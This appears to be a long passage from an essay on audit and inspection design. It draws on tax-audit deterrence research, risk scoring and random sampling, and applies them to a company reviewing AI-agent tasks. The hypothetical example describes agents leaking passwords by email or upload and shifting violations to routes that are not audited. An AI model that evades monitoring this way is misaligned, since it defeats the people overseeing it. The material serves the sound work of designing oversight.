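Suppose that in 50 of the company's 100,000 weekly tasks, a contractor has something to gain from a violation, and the company can't tell in advance which 50. If the company spreads its 1,000 reviews uniformly, it audits 1% of tasks. That is a tenth of the 10% threshold, so all 50 violations go ahead. The company would need 10,000 reviews a week to deter them at a uniform rate.

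With only 1,000 reviews, it could pick nearly 10,000 tasks at random, announce which ones before work starts, and review just over 10% of them. This deters about five violations a week, while the uniform rate deterred none. Edward Lazear (2006) and Jan Eeckhout, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd (2010) developed the economic theory of such crackdowns, using speeding drivers as an example.

The announcement is essential. If contractors don't know which tasks the company has picked, each task has a 10% chance of being in the crackdown and a 10% chance of review if it is, so its overall chance of review is 1%, the same as before. The drawback of the announcement is that a clean record in the announced tasks would not show how contractors behave in the rest.

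Concentrating audits can also be the wrong choice. If a rate of 1% were enough to stop half of the contractors, the uniform rate would deter 25 violations, while the crackdown would still deter only about five. The choice depends on how many people each increase in the rate would deter. Kolokoltsov and colleagues report a related result by Avenhaus and Kilgour about an inspector with two inspectees. The inspector should put all his effort into one inspectee, chosen at random, if each extra hour adds more to the chance of detection than the hour before, and divide his effort between them if each hour adds less.

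Choosing tasks by the company's risk score works better than a random crackdown. The 2,000 highest-scoring tasks contain 25 of the 50 violations, and slightly more than 200 reviews keep those tasks above the threshold. If contractors know the audit rate and respond to it, this prevents all 25 violations. Raising the rate from 10% to 50% deters nobody else, so the company can use the remaining reviews, nearly 800, elsewhere. In the first section, it used all 1,000 reviews on these tasks and caught 12.5 violations. The deterrence result assumes that contractors cannot move their violations into lower-scoring tasks.

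Deterring the 25 violations in the other 98,000 tasks would take about 9,800 more reviews. If a review costs 1 and a prevented violation saves 50, the first 200 reviews save 1,250. The other 9,800 would save another 1,250, which is less than the 9,800 they would cost, so the company should leave those 25 violations undeterred. Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that Becker's theory has the same implication for crime. Crime and fighting it are both costly, so some optimal amount of crime minimizes the total cost to society.

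### Full enforcement for some, exemption for others

*Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* studies the same choice for a tax authority that cannot afford to deter every firm. In its model, the lowest audit rate that deters is one divided by the total charge per unit of evaded tax. The contractor's threshold follows the same rule. A caught violation leaves him 100 worse off than a successful one, which is ten times his gain of 10, so the rate is one in ten. The tax authority still has to choose which firms to audit.

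The best audit policy depends on whether auditing becomes more or less valuable as reported profits rise. If it becomes more valuable, as it can under a steeply progressive tax, enforcement should be all-or-nothing. The authority should either audit a whole class of firms, up to a profit limit shared by all the audited classes, or exempt the class from profit audits. If auditing becomes less valuable, each class can have its own limit, with no audits above it.

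Firms also report the information that determines their class, so if one class is exempt, firms from the others will claim to belong to it. The authority therefore has to check that firms claiming the exemption qualify for it, even though it doesn't audit their profits. In a calibrated illustration, the tax gap (the tax that firms owe but don't pay) is 0.151 if the authority ignores the classes and 0.140 if firms classify themselves honestly. If firms can lie and the authority checks their classification, the gap is 0.148, so about two thirds of the benefit of using the classes is lost. If it doesn't check, the gap is 0.186, which is worse than ignoring the classes. The company would make the same mistake if it exempted tasks that a contractor had labelled as low-risk without checking the labels.

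*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* also works out how high a single uniform rate should be, given that it deters only people with enough at stake. The stake is the difference between getting away with a violation and getting caught, which is 100 for the contractor above. A rate p deters everyone whose stake is at least the gain divided by p, so raising the rate deters those with the most to lose first. The best rate is the point beyond which deterring a few more people is not worth the extra audits.

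Suppose that each would-be violator gains 10 and that stakes are spread evenly between 50 and 250. There is one would-be violator for every 250 tasks, an audit costs 1, and deterring a violation is worth 50. At a rate of 10%, the auditor deters everyone with a stake of at least 100, which is three quarters of the would-be violators. Per would-be violator, the audits cost 25 and the deterrence is worth 37.5. Deterring the last quarter would require a rate of 20%, which costs another 25 but is worth only another 12.5. The best rate in this example is exactly 10%, which leaves a quarter of the would-be violators undeterred.

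Continued violations under such a policy are therefore not evidence that it has failed. The auditor needs to know how stakes are distributed, but a rough estimate may be enough. If his estimate of the share of people with stakes below any given level is never off by more than five percentage points, the theorem limits his loss to 5 per would-be violator in this example.

The problem is harder when a violator has several ways to do the same thing. If an agent can leak a password by email or through a file upload, auditing only the emails will move the leak to the uploads. The auditor has to raise the rate on both routes to deter anyone who can use either. The same paper proves that choosing which combinations of routes to cover is NP-hard when the number of inspections has a fixed limit, so no known method can solve every large case efficiently. If the auditor can instead buy any number of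 inspections at a fixed price each, the problem can be solved efficiently.

### Safety in numbers

The calculations so far treat each violator separately, but under a fixed budget, each one's chance of being caught depends on what the others do. If more people make suspicious claims, the auditor has to spread the same number of audits over more claims, so each liar is less likely to be caught. Das and colleagues design audit rules for the case where claimants settle on the stable pattern of behaviour that is worst for the auditor.

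In the earlier example, half of the 1,000 claimants are entitled to 1 and half to 2. Suppose an auditor can do 150 audits and uses them all on claims for 2. If everyone is honest, there are 500 such claims, and each has a 30% chance of being audited. This is above the 25% threshold, so nobody wants to start lying. But if everyone claims 2, the chance falls to 15%, and people entitled to 1 can expect to gain by lying. The same budget and rule can therefore sustain either universal honesty or universal lying.

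Das and colleagues prove that with 250 audits or fewer in such a case, no audit rule can rule out the outcome where everyone lies. With more than 250, the auditor can rule it out by promising to spend the whole budget on claims for 2 if too many come in. If the promise works, he needs only slightly more than 125 audits to keep the audit rate on the 500 honest claims above the threshold. The other half of his capacity goes unused, but lying could spread if he gave it up.

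The company's targeted reviews have the same weakness. Slightly more than 200 reviews are enough for 2,000 high-scoring tasks. But if contractors started cutting corners together and the number of high-scoring tasks rose to 20,000, even all 1,000 reviews would cover only 5% of them, half the threshold. Cutting the review team to the size that a quiet week requires would therefore be risky.

### Do violators calculate this way?

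These models assume that violators know the audit rate, but only the rate they believe deters them. A contractor who thinks the company inspects 5% of tasks will violate even if the true rate is 10%. Experience may not correct him quickly, because someone who violates ten times at a 10% audit rate has a 35% chance of never being caught. The policy therefore includes publicizing the audit rate and making penalties visible to other contractors, who might otherwise conclude from not being caught that nobody is checking.

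The models also assume that people calculate correctly and care only about their average payoff. Someone who dislikes risk would stop violating at an audit rate below the threshold, while someone who enjoys risk would stop only at a rate above it. Kolokoltsov and colleagues relax the assumption of correct calculation by modelling a large population in which people look at how others are doing and switch to whatever seems more profitable. Violating stops being profitable at the same threshold, but a new audit rate would take time to change behaviour because people respond to what they see. The next section covers the evidence on how strongly real taxpayers respond to audits.

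Finally, the penalty has to be one the company will impose. If it waives the penalty for half of the violations it catches, the contractor's average loss falls from 90 to 45 and the threshold rises from 10% to 18%. Setting a very large penalty may make this worse, since managers could be reluctant to ruin a contractor over a gain of 10. The law can also limit penalties, and small contractors may be unable to pay.

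Heavy penalties are especially harmful when auditors make mistakes. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* compares combinations of detection and penalty that deter equally well. A firm that isn't harmed by false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, because audits are expensive. A planner who counts the harm to innocent people prefers milder penalties and more detection. If the company set the loss at 990 to make its 1% rate work, a contractor whom a reviewer wrongly accused would lose 99 times what he could have gained by cheating.

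## How much deterrence audits have produced

The contractor in the previous section stops breaking the rule once the audit rate passes his 10% threshold. In a real population, more audits should improve behaviour gradually, and only field evidence can show by how much.

Most evidence on audit deterrence comes from taxes, where economists separate two effects. Specific deterrence is the change in behaviour among people who have been audited, and general deterrence is the change among everyone else. Specific deterrence is much easier to measure, because a tax authority can audit some people at random and compare them with people it did not audit. An organisation that reviews 1% of its cases depends mainly on general deterrence, for which the evidence is much weaker.

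### Income that someone else reports

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest.

Danish employers and banks report most income directly to the tax authority, and the audits found that less than 1% of this income was missing from people's returns. People had left out roughly 40% of the income that only they were responsible for reporting. Most Danes evade little tax, apparently because they have little opportunity to do so.

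In the year after the experiment's audits, people who had been audited declared more self-reported income than people who had not. The tax authority also sent letters to randomly chosen audited and unaudited people, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that half of their group would be. Both letters raised self-reported income, and the threat of a certain audit raised it more. People therefore respond to the audit probability they are told, although 50% and 100% are both far above any normal audit rate.

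The company in the running example could use the same distinction. If a system log records every file that an agent deletes, and a program checks the log against the agent's permissions, contractors can hardly hide deletions, so reviewers add little by looking for them. Reviewers add more by looking for violations that would otherwise appear only in the agent's or the contractor's own account of the work.

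### What people do after an audit

In the basic economic model of tax evasion, an audit should not change anyone's later behaviour, because taxpayers already know the audit rate and the penalties and so learn nothing from it (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025, *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*). Real taxpayers may decide after an audit that audits are more common than they had thought, or less common. In some laboratory experiments people cheat more just after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, named for the mistaken belief that a second bomb will not land in the same crater.

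Outside the laboratory, the first reaction seems to be more common. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) studied random audits of more than 53,000 returns from the UK's self-assessment system, in which people calculate and report their own income. Audits raised the tax that people reported for five years afterwards. This extra tax made up 60% to 65% of all the revenue from the audits, or £1.50 to £1.90 for each pound recovered directly. The effect lasted longer for stable kinds of income. That would make sense if audits work partly by showing the tax authority what someone earns, since a steady income is hard to under-report once the authority has seen it.

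*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in the United States. Using the IRS's random audits, it estimated that an audited person's later tax payments add at least three times the revenue of the audit itself. The effect lasted at least 14 years, according to a summary by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Academic Research on Tax Compliance* (2021), a list of findings, gives a third estimate second-hand, crediting DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018) with a ratio of about 1.5 over five to eight years.

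Much of the gap between 1.5 and 3 may come from how many years each estimate covers. Averaged over those years, the two American estimates are both between 0.2 and 0.3 of the original audit revenue per year, and the British one is between 0.3 and 0.4.

Specific deterrence also changes which audits look worthwhile. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, each additional dollar spent auditing people with below-median incomes directly recovers about $1, compared with about $3 for people between the 90th and 99th percentiles. An agency that counted only these direct recoveries would conclude that audits of poorer taxpayers barely pay for themselves. When Boning and colleagues add the later payments, the returns are $5 for people with below-median incomes and more than $12 for taxpayers above the 90th percentile.

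### Who responds

In the British data, only people whose returns contained errors reported more tax afterwards. *The Deterrence Effect of Real-World Operational Tax Audits*, which covers ordinary audits instead of random ones, similarly found that reported income rose and stayed higher, except among taxpayers whose audits found no extra income. Beer and colleagues mention earlier research in which people reported less after an audit that found nothing, possibly because some of them had hidden income and learned that an auditor could miss it.

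If this pattern holds for the company's contractors, specific deterrence will be roughly proportional to the number of violations that reviewers find. Targeting, which finds 25 times as many violations as uniform sampling, would then correct about 25 times as many contractors. This is another reason to target, even if nobody knows the audit rate. The benefit depends on the reviewers' sensitivity, because every violation that a reviewer examines but misses may encourage the contractor to try again.

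*Academic Research on Tax Compliance* also cites a finding by DeBacker and colleagues that sophisticated individuals and corporations misreported more aggressively after an audit. One possible reason is that they treat the audit as information about what examiners look for.

### Cheap audits

Beer and colleagues report that the IRS conducted more than 80% of its audits in person in the 1990s, but about 85% by mail by 2023. An in-person audit costs the IRS $6,418 on average and a mail audit $564, so it can do eleven mail audits for the cost of one in-person audit.

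Beer and colleagues examined about 380,000 self-employed taxpayers to find out what the cheaper audits achieve. For tax year 2014, the IRS had audited more than 3,000 of them in person and almost 14,000 by mail. It chose them by risk, so they were not comparable with the other 360,000. Beer and colleagues reweighted the data until the groups matched on more than 200 variables, including the IRS's own risk score, and then compared how each group's reported tax changed over time.

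The effect depended heavily on when the audit began. After an early in-person audit, one that began before the taxpayer had filed the next year's return, reported tax rose by an average of 42%, or $2,500, over the following two years. After a late one, it rose by 21%, or $1,600. A late mail audit raised reported tax by 26%, or $1,294, in its first year. But after an early mail audit, taxpayers reported 3% less tax in the first year and 6% less in the second. About half of all mail audits are early.

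Beer and colleagues could not explain the difference. The impersonal letter and the narrow questions can't be the whole reason, because late audits by mail have both and they work. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because results for returns from 2010 to 2013 were similar. The IRS may pick people for early letters for some reason that the 200 variables don't capture. The safest lesson for someone designing a review programme is that a quick, partial review can have a different effect from a full one, perhaps even the opposite, and needs its own comparison group.

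### When the audit rate falls for everyone

General deterrence is harder to study because a national audit rate applies to everybody at once. Budget cuts at the IRS created an opportunity to study it. Between tax years 2008 and 2014, the audit rate for people with incomes of $1 million or more fell from 10.8% to 2.6%, and the rates for other groups fell too. Over the same period, the IRS continued the random research audits that measure misreporting.

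Alan Plumley and three colleagues combined the two in *Silver Lining*, which the IRS (2024) published in its research bulletin. They divided taxpayers into 12 groups by income and type of return, and tested whether people misreported more when their group's audit rate had been lower two years earlier. The delay allows time for people to hear about audits. The table gives the estimated change in misreporting when the audit rate rises by one percentage point, first with and then without an adjustment for changes that affected all taxpayers in a given year. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% significance level.

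| Part of the return | Adjusted for year | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Total tax after refundable credits | +4.9% | +9.9%* |
| Wages and salaries | −2.2% | −5.1%* |
| Pensions, interest, dividends, benefits | −3.0% | −5.2% |
| Partnership income, capital gains, alimony | −2.1% | −11.9%* |
| Sole-trader, farm and rental income | +0.3% | +0.5% |
| Deductions and exemptions | −10.4%* | −1.8% |
| Tax credits | −21.8%* | −14.9%* |

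Only the result for tax credits is significant in both versions. In their summary, the IRS researchers quote the unadjusted figure for wages and the adjusted one for deductions, which makes the pattern look more consistent than it is. They found no deterrent effect on total tax, and the estimate was in the opposite direction. They suspect this result comes from people with modest incomes and no business, who file more than half of all returns. Changes in tax law that affected some groups more than others could also have distorted the estimates, because the study does not control for them.

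The percentages are fragile. Many returns contain no misreporting, so the researchers added $1 to every amount before taking logarithms, which can make the results depend on whether amounts are in dollars or thousands of dollars. They tried a related transformation but dropped it because its results were highly sensitive to the scale.

Earlier studies produced much larger estimates. Plumley and colleagues list three that compared US states and estimated that general deterrence brings in six, nine and eleven times as much revenue as the audits do directly. A study of individual returns estimated twice as much, but the effect was statistically significant only for high incomes. The US Treasury uses a factor of three and calls it conservative. Estimates across all the studies range from zero to eleven, so they can be used to support almost any audit budget.

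There is better evidence that news of enforcement spreads between people who are connected. *Silver Lining* cites a study by William Boning and others (2020) in which firms paid more tax after the IRS contacted another client of the same tax preparer. Some studies also found that the effects of enforcement spread between neighbours or within families, while others found mixed results or no spread. These effects are real in some settings, but nobody can add them up into a national effect, because most taxpayers belong to several such networks.

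### Roads and town halls

Audits of public spending allow a cleaner test, since researchers can sometimes measure the theft without relying on the auditors. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but officials told a randomly chosen group of villages before construction began that an audit was certain. When the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from them, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with the villages' accounts.

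Missing spending fell by about eight percentage points, from a little under 30% of the cost. This fall measures deterrence directly, because the villagers changed their behaviour before any auditor arrived. Still, most of the loss remained even when an audit was certain. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which seldom prove theft, so the chance of punishment remained well below 100%. The audits also failed to deter favouritism, as project leaders gave more jobs to their relatives.

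Brazil's federal government chose which municipalities to audit by public lottery. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the lottery to compare municipalities that had already been audited with those facing their first audit. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities, and legal action against their officials was 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues fitted a model of politicians' incentives to these results and used it to attribute most of the fall to fear of legal consequences and little of it to fear of losing elections. The 8% measures specific deterrence, meaning the effect on municipalities that had been audited, and excludes any effect of the lottery on those that had never been drawn.

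### Random inspections against targeted ones

Two studies compare the methods directly. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 960 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, run with the state's environmental regulator. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants but had to assign the extra visits at random instead of letting its staff choose.

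In an experiment by Duflo and colleagues, extra inspections assigned at random raised compliance with pollution limits only slightly. These inspections turned up fewer extreme polluters than the ones staff had chosen. Left to their own judgment, staff visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit the plants they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using simulations from a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by staff reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

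Inspectors can use discretion to spare their friends or collect bribes. In Gujarat, the benefit of the staff's knowledge of the plants evidently outweighed the harm from discretion. Discretion might do more harm than good where staff know little about individual cases or the auditor has reason to distrust them.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspected workplaces chosen at random from a list of those with high injury rates. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection averted 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. They then used machine learning to predict which workplaces would benefit most from inspection. OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces.

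A simpler rule, inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries, would have averted almost as many injuries. At OSHA, a risk score was therefore a good substitute for a prediction of what an inspection would achieve. In principle the two rules could select very different workplaces, because inspecting a dangerous workplace might change nothing. Like the Gujarat figure, this result measures harm averted. It doesn't account for how uninspected workplaces would behave if they learned the targeting rule, so it can't show that OSHA should give up all random inspections.

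### Certainty against severity

The evidence on crime suggests that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment, as *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin 2013) concluded in a review. Visible policing where crime is concentrated reduces crime, for example, but Nagin found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters enough people to justify the cost. The threshold formula does not capture this difference, because in it doubling what a violator loses has about the same effect as doubling the chance of detection.

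An extra year at the end of a ten-year sentence is far off, so this research doesn't show how a first fine would affect a company. But it is evidence against keeping a 1% audit rate and setting the contractor's loss at 990. There is also some evidence from taxes that audits can improve compliance without any penalty. After Norway randomly audited a single item on tax returns, the people found in error complied better for the next six years, although they had paid no penalty.

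Nagin also found that people's beliefs about punishment are only loosely connected to actual punishment. Tax authorities have the same difficulty. Beer and colleagues cite a survey of people the IRS had audited. Most of those audited in person knew it, but most of those audited by mail said they had not been audited. They also cite the US National Taxpayer Advocate's figure that 40% of people audited by mail do not respond to the audit letters or to the formal notice of extra tax that follows. An audit that taxpayers don't notice may recover money, but it can hardly make them think audits are common.

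Firms can also overestimate their chance of an audit, and those in Uruguay tended to do so in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023). Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues sent letters to more than 20,000 firms there, and some of the letters gave true figures on audit rates and penalties. Letters about audits made firms pay more tax, but the increase did not vary with the stated audit rate in the way the economic model predicts. Bergolo and colleagues suggest that audits frighten firms much as a scarecrow frightens birds.

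In Denmark, by contrast, the stated probability did matter. The Danish letters gave a probability of either 50% or 100%, while the Uruguayan letters reported much lower rates, so people may be bad at telling small probabilities apart. If so, a contractor will probably react to learning that the company reviews his work, but hardly at all to learning that it has raised the rate from 1% to 2%.

### What audits cost the people audited

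The revenue figures above exclude the cost to the person or firm under audit. *Real Effects of Tax Audits* (Belnap, Hoopes and colleagues, 2024) used the IRS's random audits of small businesses and found that audited firms were more likely to close. Because the IRS chose these firms by chance, the audits must have caused the difference. Some of the firms may have survived only by underpaying their taxes, in which case their closure is partly a gain for honest competitors. Even so, a programme that picks firms at random imposes part of this cost on firms that did nothing wrong.

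Inspections don't always do this kind of damage. An earlier study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012), found that random safety inspections in California reduced injuries by 9.4%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales and no detectable effect on firm survival. One possible reason for the difference is that a tax audit takes money from a firm, whereas a safety inspection may save it money by preventing accidents.

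### What a percentage point has bought

We can compare these results by converting each to the effect of one percentage point of coverage, which is one more audit for every 100 people or firms. The conversion assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the number of audits, which is a big assumption for Indonesia, where coverage rose by 96 points.

| Where | Effect of one more point of coverage | What it measures |
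|---|---|---|
| US self-employed, early audit in person | About $25 more reported tax per taxpayer | Specific deterrence |
| US self-employed, early audit by mail | About $1 less reported tax per taxpayer | Specific deterrence |
| US individuals, tax credits | 15% to 22% less misreporting | General deterrence |
| US individuals, sole-trader and rental income | No detectable effect | General deterrence |
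| Indonesian village roads | 0.08 points less missing spending | Deterrence by announced audits |
| US workplaces with high injury rates | 2.4 fewer serious injuries per 100 workplaces over five years | Harm averted |

Raising audit coverage by one percentage point is also expensive. Americans filed 164.4 million individual returns for tax year 2020, so it would take about 1.6 million more audits. At the average costs above, these would cost roughly $0.9 billion if done by mail or $10.6 billion if done in person.

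Much of the variation in deterrence comes from differences in what auditors can verify. More audits add little deterrence for wages, because employers already report them. They also appear to add little for sole-trader income, because the IRS researchers note that examiners often can't establish the true figure, so the taxpayer has little to fear from them. The researchers' random audits would miss much of the same income, so they may have failed to measure some of the deterrence. The estimated effects are largest for credits and deductions, which taxpayers can claim freely but examiners can ask them to prove.

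The Danish experiment did find a response in self-reported income, which seems to contradict the American result, but each Dane in it had either gone through a thorough audit or received a letter about his own return. The American study tested whether people notice a small change in a national statistic two years later, without being told about it. Indonesian villagers, like the Danes, had direct notice, since they knew that auditors were coming to their own road. The effects are clearest where the audit or the threat of one was personal, and they weaken as it becomes more remote.

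Raising the company's review rate from 1% to 2% would take another 1,000 reviews a week, and the studies give little reason to expect that contractors would notice. The company would probably get more deterrence from its existing reviews by telling each contractor when it has reviewed his work and what it found, and by concentrating on violations that a reviewer can prove.

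## Scoring cases for risk: tax audits and their random samples

An auditor who wants to focus on likely violations needs a way to rank unexamined cases. The IRS has used statistical models for this since the 1970s. It also audits a random sample of taxpayers, partly to supply the data for the ranking.

### From score to audit

The best-known IRS score comes from its discriminant function, or DIF. The formula is secret, but historically it has been a form of linear discriminant analysis. In this method, analysts use past returns whose correct tax the IRS knows to set a weight for each item on a return. They choose the weights so that the weighted total best separates returns that needed a significant correction from returns that did not. A new return scores high if it resembles the ones that needed correcting.

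A return with a high score goes through further review before the IRS audits it. GAO's *IRS Return Selection* (2015) describes this process in the division that handles small businesses and self-employed people. In fiscal year 2013, about 1,553,000 individual returns scored above the DIF threshold. In a step called classification, IRS auditors reviewed 152,000 of them to judge which returns deserved an audit and which items to examine. They sent 139,000 on for assignment, and the IRS selected 77,000 for audit, about one in 20 of the returns above the threshold.

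The division has some safeguards against abuse of this discretion. Staff who classify a return cannot later audit it, and managers check about 10% of classifications. But a field manager could drop a DIF return by stamping it, without giving a written reason. Some managers told GAO they had no auditor in the area with the right skills, so a taxpayer's chance of an audit depended partly on where they lived.

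The score's quality is hard to judge from ordinary audits. TIGTA's *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019) found that, for most classes of return, the highest scores usually did not lead to the largest tax assessments, and recommended that the IRS find out why. The IRS disagreed, replying that its random audits support the score and that TIGTA's results gave it nothing to act on.

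The finding does not prove that the score is bad. DIF predicts whether a return needs a significant correction, not how much tax is missing. The lower-scoring returns in the comparison may also have been unusual, since staff had looked at them and decided they were worth auditing. Random audits allow a fairer test because nobody has screened the returns for signs of trouble.

### The random audits behind the score

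From the 1960s, the IRS collected its data through the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, which audited random samples of returns line by line. People who had given no cause for suspicion had to justify every entry, and the programme became unpopular in Congress. Its last round covered returns for 1988. The IRS cancelled a larger round in 1995 and started a replacement, the National Research Program, in the early 2000s.

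The new programme audited about 15,000 returns a year in the period that Henderson and colleagues describe. These audits still check returns almost line by line, whereas ordinary audits focus on particular issues. The IRS uses the results to fit DIF, to estimate the tax gap, and to meet a federal requirement to estimate how much it wrongly pays out in tax credits.

TIGTA's staffing figures for fiscal years 2014 to 2016 give a rough idea of how much staff time research audits take. Revenue agents, who handle the most complex returns, completed about 42 research audits per staff year, compared with 58 audits chosen by DIF. Research audits took up 8% of the time these agents spent on individual returns in 2014 and 22% in 2016.

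Random audits burden honest people, as critics object, and they are not aimed at areas where the IRS already knows that people cheat. In the data that Henderson and colleagues used, about half of the research audits each year changed the tax by less than $200. For 2014, that means about 6,800 people went through a nearly complete audit that barely changed their tax. But the IRS needs these cases, because it has to build a risk score from examples of both honest and dishonest returns.

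Staff shortages have recently done more than these objections to shrink the programme. The IRS cut its samples for 2017 and 2019 to 4,000 returns. It made the 2017 cut in two steps, after it had already sent returns out for audit, and it continued the audits of 862 people outside the final sample because examiners had found problems. A sample of 4,000 has an average of 45 returns in each of the 88 strata, and its margin of error is about 1.7 times as wide as that of the original sample of 11,581.

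The pressure has since increased. The US National Taxpayer Advocate reported that the IRS lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of 2025. Research audits are an obvious candidate for further cuts because they recover less money than targeted audits, and their main benefit, better risk scores, comes years later.

### What a score cannot learn from its own picks

An organisation that retrains its risk score on the results of targeted audits alone could save the cost of random ones, but it would know the outcomes only for cases that someone chose to audit. Statisticians call these outcomes selective labels.

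Suppose the company in the running example reviews only tasks from its 2,000 highest-scoring ones, most of which involve deleting files. Its agents then also start leaking passwords by email, in 200 of the other 98,000 tasks each week. The company retrains its score every week on the 1,000 tasks it has just reviewed. None of them contains a leak, so retraining makes the score better at detecting bad deletions but not email leaks. After a year, the company has reviewed 52,000 tasks and missed 10,400 leaks. Its records look fine because reviewers have kept finding about 12.5 violations a week, as the score predicted.

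Retraining lowers the score of a harmless kind of task that was ranked too high, because reviewers examine those tasks and find nothing. If the score ranks a dangerous kind too low, nobody examines those tasks and the mistake remains. Over time, the remaining errors will tend to be violations that the score misses.

If the company moved 100 of its 1,000 reviews to random draws from the other 98,000 tasks, it would find one leak about every five weeks, but it would catch 11.25 of the old violations each week instead of 12.5. One leak may be enough, because a person who sees it can search the rest of the email tasks for others.

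The IRS avoids selective labels by fitting DIF only to random audits, but this wastes the information from targeted audits. Henderson and colleagues found that models trained only on their random audits recovered between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less over the whole period than models trained on all of them. Training on both kinds of audit therefore seems best, though Henderson and colleagues warn that it can make biases worse unless the model corrects for how the targeted cases were chosen.

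### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

Unequal selection also distorts estimates of how common violations are, unless the auditor divides each result by the chance of selecting that case. The IRS does this in its research audits, and statisticians call it inverse-probability weighting.

Say that the company reviews 500 of its 2,000 high-scoring tasks, or one in four, and 500 of the other 98,000, or one in 196. In one week the reviewers find six violations among the high-scoring tasks and none elsewhere. The estimate is

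6 × 4 + 0 × 196 = 24 violations

The next week reviewers find six again, plus one among the lower-scoring tasks, and the estimate rises to 6 × 4 + 1 × 196 = 220. The true number is 50, so neither estimate is close. But over many weeks the estimates average out to 50, because reviewers find something among the lower-scoring tasks in only about one week out of eight.

These estimates are no noisier than those from a uniform sample of 1,000. Both have a standard deviation of about 70 violations, because the mixed design is more precise for high-scoring tasks and less precise for the rest. The mixed design also catches about 6.4 violations a week, compared with 0.5 for the uniform sample and 12.5 when all reviews go to high-scoring tasks.

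In the IRS's research audits for 2014, the average audited return had $5,024 of misreported tax. The IRS deliberately oversamples types of return with more at stake, and weighting the results to correct for this lowers the average to $1,218. Across 143 million returns, the correction reduces the estimate of total misreported tax from $718 billion to $174 billion, before any allowance for what examiners missed.

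The method requires the auditor to know every case's probability of selection, and none of these probabilities can be zero. Ordinary IRS audits meet neither condition. Staff judgement affects which high-scoring returns are audited, so nobody knows what chance each one had. An organisation that wants to use its targeted reviews for estimation should make the final selection at random and record the probabilities.

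### One rule for revenue and estimation

Henderson and colleagues tested whether a single selection rule could both recover tax and estimate total misreporting, instead of using a separate programme for each. The first section described their data and how they compared random with greedy selection. Every rule picked returns at random for the first two years, because audit results took time to arrive. After that, a model used 500 items from each return to predict how much tax an audit would add.

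Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, works in four steps:

1. Audit the returns with the highest predictions. In the best settings, these took 80% of the budget.
2. Sort the remaining returns into bins with similar predictions.
3. For each remaining audit, choose a bin at random, favouring bins with higher predictions, and then draw a return from that bin at random. Every bin keeps a minimum chance of selection.
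4. Estimate average misreporting by inverse-probability weighting.

A simpler rule assigned 90% of the budget to the cases with the highest predictions and 10% to a random sample. In the table below, "average error" is how far off the estimates were on average, and "typical error" also includes how much they varied from run to run.

| Selection rule and estimate | Tax recovered | Average error | Typical error |
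|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 13.1% |
| All greedy, model estimate | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 21.5% |
| 10% random, model estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 10.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random part only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 40.8% |
| Adaptive bins, set for more revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 34.2% |
| Adaptive bins, set for less noise | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 26.8% |

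The experiment doesn't show that selecting a tenth of audits at random reduces revenue, because the confidence intervals for revenue overlap for all the rules except the fully random one.

It is less clear which estimate is best. Henderson and colleagues prefer adaptive bins because the estimates are unbiased, and they consider biased ones unacceptable for many public purposes. But the model estimate with 10% random audits had the smallest typical error, smaller even than that of a fully random sample. The company might reasonably prefer it for a weekly figure, but would be unable to measure its bias. Henderson and colleagues could measure the bias only because they already had the true result for every return.

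The experiment was also easier than real audit selection in that each rule could audit around 5% of its pool, while the IRS audits less than 1% of individual returns. Because the greedy rule's predictions were often wrong, it kept picking many returns that a random sample might have included, which helped it keep learning. Henderson and colleagues caution that this accidental exploration may not be enough with a larger population.

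None of these figures includes deterrence. Henderson and colleagues cite the limits of old data. They also explain that economic models of deterrence make strong assumptions about whether taxpayers know the audit rate, and that there is little evidence on this. They suggest that the minimum selection probability in adaptive bin sampling might help deter people.

### What the score should predict

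A score can predict whether an audit will find any error or how many dollars it will recover, and the choice can change who is selected. Suppose one taxpayer has a 90% chance of owing an extra $1,000, and another has a 25% chance of owing an extra $32,000. Ranking by the chance of an error puts the first taxpayer ahead, while ranking by expected dollars puts the second ahead, with $8,000 against $900.

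Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, tested both targets on about 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014. In the random audits, misreporting became more common as income rose, and the largest misreported amounts were in the top tenth of incomes. In its ordinary audits after 2010, however, the IRS audited people with incomes between about $6,700 and $26,000 at a higher rate than any group with higher incomes.

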